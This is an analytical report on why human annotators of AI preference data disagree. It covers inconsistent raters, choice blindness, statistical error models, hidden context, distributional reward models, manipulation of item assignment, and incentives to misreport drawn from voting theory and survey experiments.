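In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to raise its output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Noise doesn't fully explain this gap, because the group as a whole rated the first prompt about 15 points higher. Either the wording shifted many people's ratings in the same direction or they saw a real difference between the requests. The comparison relies on one researcher's judgement that the two requests are equivalent, and there were only seven pairs in all.

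### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated a small project by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and taking a majority vote, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. They compared votes drawn from all annotators with those drawn only from the more consistent half or only from the less consistent half.

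According to the paper's appendix, 17 verdicts flipped when only the consistent half voted and 11 when only the inconsistent half did. Together these make 28 of 150 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure appears to combine them. Removing the inconsistent annotators alone changed about 11% of verdicts, which is still a large effect for a routine cleaning step.

Inconsistency in the PluriHarms ratings may not reflect noise, because nobody rated the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues instead grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with random sets of that person's ratings. By this measure, someone who rates every prompt about self-harm near 100 will look more consistent than someone who rates requests for safety advice differently from requests for methods, although the second person may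 be reading more carefully.

The consistent half also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements. But people with strict views may equally be applying them across a whole theme, in which case the filter mainly removes lenient raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

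Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether race, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures predicted which annotators would be inconsistent, and found no effect large enough to be useful. In their model, differences between prompt themes account for more than four times as much variation as stable differences between annotators. With 97 people, the study can't rule out small demographic effects, but a developer who turned away a demographic group would lose that group's opinions and do little for consistency. It would make more sense to find the topics on which answers are unstable and ask about them differently.

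### Annotators who defend choices they did not make

Developers who can't afford repeats might ask annotators to explain their answers instead, but *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about treating a good explanation as evidence of a considered judgement. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. For four of the pairs, the page after their choice showed the response they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify that choice.

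Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases. The other 91% went unnoticed, or at least unreported. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments found similar rates when people chose between photographs of faces.

This does not mean that 91% of preferences are empty. In 69 of the 200 cases, the justification described the response the person had originally chosen, which suggests that some trace of the preference survived. In 42 cases it described the substituted response, and in 71 it was too vague to match either. The page showed only one response, whereas professional annotation tools often keep both in view. An ordinary project would also have recorded the original click correctly.

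The experiment does weaken the case for using explanations to test sincerity. One participant chose a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, was then shown another that wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and praised the second one's "specific and accurate information". If honest people can give reasons for a choice they never made, a fluent reason is weak evidence that a label reflects the annotator's own judgement.

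### Why noise need not cancel out

Purely random errors narrow the measured gaps between responses but, given enough data, leave their order intact. If everyone prefers A and 10% of labels are wrong, the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula gives A a lead of about 2.2. If 30% are wrong, the lead falls to 0.85.

Another of Wu's experiments shows the same pattern in trained models. Wu randomly flipped between 10% and 50% of the HH-RLHF labels, trained two small reward models on the result, and measured the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. Flipping 16.3% of the labels halved this gap for the model with 86 million parameters, while the model with 2 billion parameters needed 32.6%. The smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred response fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped and 4.5 points with 30%, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone would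 probably miss the damage.

A developer could partly compensate for a halved gap by optimising harder for the score. The thresholds also apply to flips added on top of errors already in HH-RLHF, which Wu puts at 10–15%, and to models much smaller than the ones companies use. More importantly, the effect depended on which labels were wrong. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the signal nearly vanished, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it. Real errors probably resemble the first case more, because people are least reliable when two responses are close.

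Errors that favor one response are worse still. Suppose that 55% of annotators prefer A, but one in ten is in a hurry and clicks the longer response, which is B. If the hurried annotators would otherwise have split like everyone else, A's share falls to 49.5% and B wins. Collecting ten times as many labels would only make the wrong result look more certain. Careless votes can also distort public leaderboards this way if they share a bias.

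### Statistical models of annotator error

Rather than removing people, a developer can estimate how reliable each one is and weight their labels accordingly. The standard method comes from the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who published it in 1979. It gives each annotator a table of probabilities: how often they answer A when the truth is A, how often they answer B when the truth is A, and so on. Nobody knows the truth at the start, so the method guesses it, for instance from majority votes, and uses the guess to fill in the tables. It then uses the tables to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the results settle. The probability that the true answer to a comparison is $t$ is

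$$P(t \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$

where $\pi_t$ is how common the answer $t$ is overall, and $C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$ is the chance that annotator $j$ would give the label they gave if $t$ were true.

Suppose A and B are equally common. One annotator, who is right 90% of the time, says A, and two others, who are each right 60% of the time, say B. The likelihood for A is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and for B it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The model therefore gives A an 80% probability, even though most of the annotators said B.

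Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied this method to MultiPref and HelpSteer2 in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. The method raised the share of comparisons classed as ties from about 12% to 29% in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, and they dropped the ties from training. On a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's and corrects for length, the full method raised a model's win rate from 35.6% to 38.3%. Without the reliability estimates, the rate was 35.8%, so the estimates seem to help. But a higher benchmark score doesn't show that the discarded disagreements were mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that many disagreements in these datasets come from differences in taste.

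The method cannot tell the two apart because it assumes one true answer per comparison. Suppose 60 annotators always prefer fuller answers and 40 always prefer brief ones. Starting from the majority vote, the method takes the fuller answer as the truth and records the 40 as nearly always wrong. Their votes for the brief answer then count as evidence for the fuller one. The method also multiplies probabilities as if annotators erred independently, so it treats votes from a group with a shared bias, or a shared plan, as independent evidence.

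*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares Dawid and Skene's model with GLAD, a simpler alternative that gives each annotator one ability score and each item a difficulty score. GLAD suits data where some items are harder than others, but it can still wrongly rate a divisive question as difficult.

### Consistent people whom these checks miss

An annotator who falsely reports B on every item about a certain policy, and makes careless errors as often as anyone else, will have the same 82% repeat consistency as an honest colleague. Attention checks won't catch this annotator, who can answer the obvious items truthfully. Someone who sincerely reads "helpful" as "emotionally supportive" will pass the checks for the same reason.

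Both may still stand out if the developer measures how often a person agrees with themselves separately from how often they agree with others. Some tools combine the two measures, such as the software in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025), which produces one reliability score with an adjustable weight. With equal weights, someone who scores 90% on self-agreement and 50% on agreement with others gets 70%, the same as someone who scores 70% on both. The first person is a steady dissenter, while the second is probably careless. Repeating more questions will not show why the first person dissents, but knowing who they are and how they understood the question might.

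## Finding context that the data leaves out

Some people consistently disagree with the majority because they have needs that the dataset doesn't record. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This makes it slightly better for most users and much worse for students who need to know how they could afford college.

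Nobody in this example answered carelessly or falsely. The training went wrong because the reward model never received the students' incomes.

### A score that depends on something unseen

Standard reward modelling assumes that each response $a$ has a single value, $u(a)$. Siththaranjan and colleagues replace this with $u(a, z)$, where $z$ stands for the hidden context. In the college example $z$ is family income, and they suppose that 80% of users have a high one. Each person picks the response that is worth more to them, given their own $z$. The reward model learns only from the overall share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$:

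$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big]$$

with ties split evenly.

Suppose information about the grant is worth 10 to a low-income student and −1 to a high-income one. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so students benefit overall from seeing it. But 80% of the comparisons go against it, and the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula scores it 1.39 below the alternative, because comparisons don't record how much each student cares.

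Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" more broadly than this report does. Their $z$ can be the annotator's identity, the day of the week or the goal the annotator was told to pursue, but also a random slip of judgement. A method that detects hidden context in their sense may therefore be detecting noise.

### Why training ranks responses by Borda count

With only two responses, the reward model gives the higher score to the one that most people prefer. With more than two, it ranks them by Borda count, or average win rate. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

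Let $r(a)$ be the score that training gives to response $a$. The formula predicts that $a$ beats $c$ with probability $\sigma(r(a) - r(c))$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Training stops when no small change to any score would fit the labels better. For each response, this happens when the predicted wins and the actual wins add up to the same total:

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

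The right-hand side is the Borda count of $a$ divided by the number of opponents. The model can misjudge individual pairs as long as its errors for each response cancel out.

Suppose $r(a)$ is higher than $r(b)$. The model then predicts that $a$ does better than $b$ against every third response, and that $a$ wins more than half of its contests with $b$. This makes the predicted total for $a$ higher than the total for $b$. Since predicted and actual totals match, $a$ also has the higher Borda count. Equal scores imply equal Borda counts, so ranking by $r$ gives the same order as ranking by Borda count.

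Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work preceded Bradley and Terry's. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the equation to hidden context and pointed out that Borda count can reward people for misreporting.

Real reward models follow Borda count only approximately, because they infer scores from features that many responses share and so cannot score each response separately. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

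### When the ranking matches average value

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and average value give the same ranking if hidden context affects all responses in the same way. Their proof requires each response's value to equal its average plus a random deviation. The deviations must be independent and follow the same distribution for every response, and the difference between two of them must have some chance of being close to zero. Slips of judgement might meet these conditions. Income in the college example does not, because it strongly affects the value of the response about the grant and barely affects the others.

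Agreement between the majority and the average is not enough to guarantee the right ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with three responses:

| Response | Value to annotators | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60% of people, 0 to 40% | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 to 90% of people, 1 to 10% | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 to everyone | 2 | 25% |

The 10% who get little from B are among the 40% who get nothing from A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 90 to 10, so the majority favours the response with the higher average value in every pair. Yet training puts B about 0.15 above A, because B beats C so reliably. Without C, A would have come first. The choice of responses to compare can therefore change the winner even when nobody's opinion changes.

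No algorithm can always recover the average from such comparisons. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. Half the people choose B in both populations. Any method that receives only the comparisons must therefore rank A and B the same way in both, and will be wrong about at least one population.

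Repeating a comparison can show how strongly someone prefers one option, if their choices are somewhat inconsistent. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study leaderboards that rank AI models by their average value to users. In their model, someone who picks A nine times out of ten values it further above B than someone who picks it six times out of ten. The number of repeats needed for each user and task grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average value that the ranking must detect. They prove that no method can improve on this growth rate.

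Their result requires independent repeats and a known relationship between strength of preference and consistency. People who remember their first answer would seem to care more than they do. Existing data also has too few votes per user. Aiyer and Shao note that the January 2024 dataset from the public leaderboard Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

Maximizing average value is also a debatable goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and Borda count tends to give extreme values less weight.

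### Learning a range of scores for each response

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores. One version learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response and predicts

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

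where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, A should win 92% of comparisons. If both standard deviations are 2, it should win only 64%. Another version divides the probability among ten fixed scores.

They summarise the result for a whole dataset as explained variance, or $r^2$. This is the variance of the mean scores across responses, divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within a response's range. A value near 1 means the text of the responses accounts for nearly all the variation in scores, while a low value means much of the variation comes from something else.

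They tested the method on HH-RLHF, whose annotators had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained models on each kind of label and on a mixture that did not show which was which.

| Labels used | $r^2$, mean and standard deviation | $r^2$, ten fixed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, unmarked | 0.53 | 0.41 |

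Both versions detected the mixture, but we can't derive a general threshold from the figures, because a value of 0.53 came from mixed labels in one version and from harmlessness labels alone in the other.

The test was also partly artificial. In the original data, most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a model could use the prompt to predict which goal applied. To remove this clue, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data for the opposite goal. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human annotators only 63% of the time when both judged for the same goal. The experiment shows that the method, used with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, could detect a large conflict that researchers had deliberately hidden, but not how well it finds subtler differences between people.

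Using the range of scores can make a reward model less likely to favour harmful responses. The researchers collected 187 pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour, and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher. An ordinary model trained on the mixture did so 25.1% of the time. The version with ten fixed scores did so 13.4% of the time when the researchers judged each response by the bottom of its range, but 32.1% of the time when they used the mean.

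### Why a wide range does not reveal the cause

A wide range of scores suggests that a response divided people, but it doesn't show why. All four explanations of the 60–40 split between A and B can produce the same range, because they produce the same labels. For a single pair, the method can't even distinguish a wide range from a small difference in quality. A one-point lead with a combined standard deviation of 4 predicts the same 60% win rate as a quarter-point lead with a standard deviation of 1. Distinguishing them requires other comparisons and assumptions about the shape of the distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore recommend that people examine the responses the method flags.

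Later tests on real disagreements were less encouraging. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how well reward models could identify the pairs of responses that had divided annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen disputed pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5. The 2023 version with a mean and standard deviation scored 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, so the gap between the ratings they gave the two responses was no better than guessing for finding disputes.

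Zhang, Wang and colleagues improved on this by training on every annotator's answer, including ties and whether each preference was slight or strong. Their version with a mean and standard deviation scored 0.615 and 0.582. A model that predicted the distribution of annotators' one-to-five ratings reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2, but even that model would rank the agreed pair above the disputed one about a third of the time. It can help choose items for further study but cannot replace asking several people about the same item.

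AI judges are not a substitute for human labels either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that an AI judge declared a winner in 73.8% of disputed pairs from MultiPref, about as often as in pairs with a clear human preference (73.1%). A developer who used only its verdicts would lose most signs that annotators disagreed.

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) describe what extra data would help narrow down why annotators disagree. An even split could mean that everyone answers at random, that there are two groups with firm, opposing preferences, or that nobody has a preference but everyone has to choose. They prove that anonymous choices between two responses cannot distinguish these cases, however many the developer collects. Repeated judgements by the same people reveal the two groups, and a "no preference" option reveals the people who don't care.

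Lasting disagreement is the rate at which two different people disagree minus the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. In the 60–40 example, it is zero if everyone prefers A but often errs, and 48 percentage points if there are two firm camps, whether or not their answers are sincere.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their rules only on simulated data built to match the theory. Their worst-case guarantee also requires a lot of data. Suppose lasting disagreement is measured on a scale where an even split between firm camps scores 1, and the amount is 0.1 away from the cut-off that decides how the developer should respond. To guarantee 95% confidence about which side of the cut-off it is on, the developer would need more than 15,000 people to judge the same pair twice. Their simulations worked with far fewer people, but most developers would still need to pool results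 from many similar items.

### What researchers found by reading the disagreements

Reading the disputed responses is a more direct approach. Zhang, Wang and colleagues developed their ten categories on 100 disagreements from each dataset, and then three of the researchers independently classified 50 new disagreements from each. A disagreement could have more than one cause, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

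| What divided the annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

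The remaining two categories each accounted for 5% or less. When only identical sets of causes counted as agreement, the researchers' classifications agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

The errors in the last row are in the AI's responses. Annotators disagreed because some missed these errors or thought them less serious. The row could easily be misread as the share of careless labels, but the table has no category for annotators who clicked at random.

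Zhang, Wang and colleagues also classified only disputed pairs. Responses often differ in length even when annotators agree, and we can't tell how much more common such differences are in disputes unless agreed pairs are classified the same way. The percentages therefore describe what researchers noticed in the texts, not measured causes of disagreement.

Asking annotators for their reasons avoids some of this guesswork. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants marked AI responses as acceptable or not and briefly explained each decision. Three people judged three responses to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of prompts, more than one response was acceptable to at least two of the three people, so a method that kept only the most popular response would have discarded another with majority support.

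That figure is weaker evidence of shared viewpoints than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of responses overall. If they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one response with majority support. The written explanations are more informative. As an example of a difference they can reveal, Chua and colleagues use the question of when Malaysia became independent. Someone thinking of the Federation of Malaya will answer 1957, and someone thinking of the formation of Malaysia, with Sabah and Sarawak, will answer 1963. Without an explanation, a vote for either year could look like a factual mistake.

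### Skewed results from honest judgements

Even a developer who knows everything about its annotators can overlook how it divided the work among them. Suppose Alice is quick to call health advice unsafe and Bob is quick to call political content unsafe. If Alice judges a health item and Bob a political one, both will probably be labelled "unsafe", but if they swap, both will probably be labelled "safe". In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) tested whether an organiser could steer a model this way without changing anybody's answer.

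Liu and colleagues used existing datasets in which many people had judged the same items, and simulated a project in which each person had time for only a few. An algorithm used people's judgements of earlier items to predict how each person would judge the new ones. It then assigned people to the new items to get as many "unsafe" judgements as possible, without access to the actual judgements of those items. Everyone kept the same workload, and every item kept the same number of judges and, in the text data, the same demographic mix. They trained a model on the resulting labels and compared it with models trained on six neutral assignments, which ignored people's judgements.

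The text data came from DICES, a collection of safety judgements about chatbot conversations.

| Design | People | Training items | Judgements per person | Change in share of new items flagged unsafe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller dataset, split 1 | 104 | 104 | 3 | +63.1 points | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| Smaller dataset, split 2 | 104 | 104 | 3 | +5.0 points | 0.05 to 12.7 |
| Larger dataset, light workload | 144 | 144 | 3 | +8.9 points | 5.0 to 13.1 |
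| Larger dataset, heavy workload | 144 | 432 | 9 | +6.1 points | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The 63-point shift is not typical. The two splits of the smaller dataset used the same 104 people and differed only in which conversations were used for training and testing, yet one shift was more than twelve times the other. In the heavy-workload design, even the direction of the shift depended on the comparison. The steered model's flagging rate was 5.5 points lower when compared with the two neutral assignments that Liu and colleagues tried first.

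One reason for the variation is that an item counts as flagged only if the model's estimated probability of "unsafe" passes 50%. In one test on split 2, the algorithm steered in the opposite direction and lowered the average probability by about 10 points. No flags changed, because no item passed 50% under the neutral models to begin with.

The neutral assignments also produced very different models. In split 1, one of the first two led to a model that flagged nothing and the other to a model that flagged about 31% of items, though nobody had steered either assignment. With three judgements per item and only 104 items, chance differences in assignment can change a model substantially.

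The results were steadier for ratings of hazards in driving videos. Forty-eight people each rated 18 of the 288 training videos, so each video had three ratings. Steering upwards raised the model's scores for new videos by 3.58 points on a 100-point scale, and steering downwards lowered them by 3.46. Both 95% intervals excluded zero. The model steered downwards was almost as accurate as the neutral models, with a mean squared error of 0.0424 against 0.0419, so an ordinary accuracy check would probably have missed the steering.

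To steer a model by assigning items to particular annotators, the organiser has to know what each annotator is strict about. When Liu and colleagues scrambled the link between people's past ratings and the videos they had rated, the gap between the models steered up and down fell from 7 points to about zero. Knowing who was strict in general didn't help the algorithm, because a strict person had to judge the same number of items under every assignment.

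An organiser with perfect knowledge could do much more. Liu and colleagues prove that honest answers can produce any pattern of majorities in a suitable group. For three responses, their construction needs 27 people, who favour one response in each pair by 15 to 12. If each person judges only one pair, the organiser can make the result for any pair 7 to 2 in line with the whole group or 6 to 3 against it by choosing who judges it. The construction relies on narrow majorities, and larger ones are harder to reverse.

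A skewed result is therefore not evidence that annotators lied. Suppose a developer finds that its model has become oddly strict about health advice and that most of the labels responsible came from a few strict annotators. A coordinated campaign could produce those labels, but so could scheduling software that happened to send those annotators the health items.

### Recording the context and testing whether it matters

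The developer should give each annotator a code so that it can link their answers without storing their name. It should also record any characteristics likely to matter, why the person wanted the response, and how they came to judge that item. Liu and colleagues advise auditors to record both the rule for assigning work and what the organiser knew when applying it.

Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that pooling everybody's feedback anonymously can give minority groups too little weight, and that several researchers have called for collecting preferences by person or group. They add that somebody still has to decide how to combine those preferences.

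The next step is to fit one reward model with the recorded context and one without it, then compare how well they predict answers held out from training. Suppose that half the annotators want a quick answer and half want a thorough one. Those who want a thorough answer choose the thorough response 90% of the time and the rest choose it 30% of the time, so it wins 60% of the time overall. Without the annotators' purpose as an input, a model can do no better than predict 60% for everyone, which gives an average log loss (a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities) of 0.67. Including the purpose can reduce the loss to 0.47.

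A model with more information can look better by chance, so the developer should also shuffle the recorded purposes among annotators and refit. If the improvement remains after the shuffle, purpose was not responsible for it. The developer can also fit a model that includes each annotator's code as an input. If the codes improve the predictions but the recorded characteristics do not, annotators differ in stable ways that the developer has not yet explained.

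The developer can test separately whether the assignment of work caused the skew by taking a sample of items, assigning new judges at random, and seeing whether the skew remains. It should do this several times, since the neutral assignments in split 1 show how far a single random draw can mislead. In future rounds, assigning some of the work at random limits how much an organiser can steer the results. When Liu and colleagues fixed half the assignments in the driving experiment by a rule that ignored people's judgements, the gap between the models steered up and down shrank from 7.0 points to 2.8.

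Finally, the developer should interview some annotators from each side of a stable split about what they took the criteria to mean. People can fluently defend choices they never made, so it is better to ask what "helpful" requires in general than to ask them to justify an old answer. The interviewer can then predict how each person will judge a few new pairs and check the predictions. If someone says a helpful reply must comfort the user, and then chooses the more comforting reply each time, their reading of "helpful" probably explains their earlier disagreement.

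These tests can show that a disagreement follows differences in income, purpose or how people read the instructions, but they can't show that everyone on either side was sincere.

### The cost of deleting honest dissent

Suppose the college company treats the low-income students' answers as noise and filters out nine-tenths of them. Votes for the grant information fall from 20% of the total to about 2%. If the chatbot originally mentioned the grant half the time and the company optimises at $\beta = 1$, the trained chatbot will mention it only 2% of the time, rather than the 20% it would have with all the labels.

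The company's quality statistics would improve, with two randomly drawn labels matching 95% of the time instead of 68%. But a test for hidden context would detect less of it, because the filter would have removed the evidence. Filters that drop whole annotators do more damage, since they also discard those students' answers about essays, deadlines and everything else.

A developer who suspects manipulation could make the same mistake. The low-income students answer consistently, agree with one another and may come from the same few schools, and an organised campaign would look the same. A developer is therefore more likely to mistake an honest minority for a campaign when its members have a lot in common.

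A safer rule is to delete only labels that are wrong no matter who gave them. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), which describes a reward model that predicts a range of quality ratings, removes labels that are logically inconsistent. It keeps cases where annotators agree on which response is better but one rates the worse response "normal" and another rates it "bad". Developers should also keep labels from people who disagree about which response is better, unless there is other evidence against them, such as repeated failures on attention checks.

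The company can keep the minority's answers without showing everyone the grant information. The chatbot could ask whether a student needs financial help, or mention the grant in one line. Keeping every dissenting label is a risk, because some may come from people who are trying to steer the model. To remove those people fairly, the company needs evidence that they answered against their own judgement, and disagreement with the majority is not enough.

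## Testing for deliberate misreporting

Annotators who sincerely hold a minority view and annotators who vote tactically can produce identical labels. The best evidence of deliberate misreporting therefore comes from changing what annotators can achieve with their answers and seeing whether they answer differently.

### How a false answer can pay

Suppose five annotators rank three responses. Three prefer A to B to C, and the other two prefer B to A to C. First place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. If everyone is honest, A beats B by 8 points to 7. The two who prefer B can reverse this by falsely ranking C above A.

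| Response | Points, honest | Points, after the false reports | Win rate, honest | Win rate, after the false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Each response's win rate is its points divided by ten, because five people each compare it with two others. Reward models rank responses roughly by average win rate, so an annotator can manipulate their rankings with the same lie.

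The two annotators need to falsify only their comparison of A with C. They answer truthfully whenever B appears, so an auditor who checked their comparisons of A with B would find only honest answers. Both have to lie, because a single liar would only bring A and B to a tie at 7 points. The tactic can backfire. If the other three respond by putting C above B, A wins with 6 points and C comes second with 5, although everyone thinks C is the worst.

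Changing the voting rule would not remove every opportunity to gain by misreporting. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings, if at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order. Under any such rule, either the same person's favourite always wins or someone can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, cite the theorem as a reason developers cannot simply take feedback at face value.

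The theorem doesn't apply to a majority vote between two options, which gives nobody a reason to lie. Ratings can also be exempt if each person has an ideal result and wants the outcome as close to it as possible. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, a rater thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest rating makes the average 5, while a false 0 lowers it to 4, closer to what the rater wants. Using the median would remove this incentive, because it is 6 either way.

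### From opportunity to motive

The theorem guarantees only that an opportunity exists somewhere. It does not show how often the opportunity arises or whether anyone would notice it and want to use it.

Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, worked out how a rational person would answer surveys about goods that are not on sale. They call a question consequential if respondents believe that their answers may influence a decision they care about. If respondents see no chance of influencing the decision, or don't care about it, every answer serves them equally well, and economic theory doesn't predict which one they will give. They may still answer honestly, or carelessly, but they have no strategic reason to lie.

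Consequential questions can encourage honesty. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, give a short proof for a single yes-or-no vote on a public project. Let $P$ be the probability that the project goes ahead and $U$ the value of an outcome to the voter. Switching from a true vote to a false one changes the voter's expected value by

$$(P_{\text{false}} - P_{\text{true}})\,(U_{\text{project}} - U_{\text{no project}})$$

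For a voter who wants the project, the second bracket is positive. A false "no" cannot make the project more likely, so the first bracket is zero or negative and the voter cannot gain from lying. The same reasoning applies to a voter who opposes the project. The proof assumes that the authority can collect the stated cost, that a "yes" never makes the project less likely, and that the vote affects no other decision.

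A choice between two chatbot responses resembles this kind of vote except that the final assumption fails, because a reward model also uses each label to score other responses. A false answer about A and C could help B, so asking simple either-or questions does not remove the incentive to misreport.

Combining this account with the voting example gives a checklist for a strategic motive:

1. The person cares what the model learns.
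2. The person believes that their answer can affect it.
3. The person knows which false answer would help.

The first two conditions make a question consequential, which gives people a reason to answer carefully as well as a reason to lie. The third makes lying tempting. How much someone has to know depends on the rule for combining answers. When a developer averages ratings, you only have to know that other people like a response more than you do. To bury a rival in a ranking, you have to know which rival is close to winning, and misjudging this could help the option you like least.

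Conitzer and colleagues note that people may have less incentive to misreport if they don't know how others voted or which rule will be used. They also warn that developers often can't guarantee this, just as they can't secure a computer by hoping that nobody learns how it works. Participants don't each have to work out the tactic, because one organiser can do so and tell many supporters what to click.

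If an annotator does not meet all three conditions, the developer should look for another explanation of their labels. Meeting all three justifies a test but does not prove misreporting, because people who could profit from a lie often tell the truth.

### What people do when their answers count

Vossler and colleagues tested the theory with 220 people in Quebec. Each person voted on 12 tree-planting projects that would cost them 10 to 75 Canadian dollars. In three of the four groups, the votes could lead to a real planting, which everyone in the session would have to pay for. These three groups had different rules for choosing a project, and one did not learn its rule until after voting. The fourth group faced no direct cost, although the researchers told all four groups that policymakers would see the results.

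The votes implied similar values for the trees in all three paying groups. In the unpaid survey, people seemed willing to pay about 30% more. For one mid-sized project, the estimated average willingness to pay was C$59.63 in the survey and C$45.05 in the paying group with the clearest rule. But the researchers could no longer detect the difference when they counted only the survey respondents who thought the authorities would give their choices more than weak consideration.

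Survey respondents who believed their answers mattered voted more like people who were spending real money. Only 30 of the 55 respondents held that belief, and the researchers had not assigned it at random, so other differences between people may explain part of the result. Even so, the result is evidence against treating influence as a sign of dishonesty.

After the vote, the researchers asked participants whether thinking about other people's votes had changed any of their own. In the two paying groups that knew the rule, 7 of 58 and 7 of 55 people said yes, compared with 13 of 52 in the group that did not know it and 1 of 55 in the survey. These answers may overstate strategic voting, because someone who votes for a project out of consideration for others would also say yes. Vossler and colleagues add that their findings may not hold for hotly debated topics, where people have firm political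 views or distrust the policymakers. Many of the questions that people most want a chatbot to answer their way are hotly debated.

Laboratory experiments can measure honesty more directly, because the researcher decides how much each outcome pays each voter. *Consequentiality and contingent values* (Poe and Vossler, 2009) combined four studies of yes-or-no votes in which the truth was the best strategy. Of 603 votes, 556 (92.2%) matched the voter's financial interest. Most of the mismatches involved small sums, so some votes will be "wrong" when little money is at stake, even if nobody can gain by misreporting.

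Rankings give people more opportunity to misreport. In *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, Kube and Puppe (2009) had 144 people vote in committees of three. Each member ranked four options, giving 4 points to the first down to 1 for the last. One member of each committee knew the others' preferences. If everyone ranked honestly, this member's second choice beat their favourite by 10 points to 9. By ranking the second choice last, they could make their favourite win and earn an extra €1.50.

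| What the informed member knew | Share who used a false ranking that would win |
|---|---|
| The others' preferences | 11.1% and 16.7% in two versions |
| The others' preferences and actual votes | 50.0% and 52.4% in two versions |

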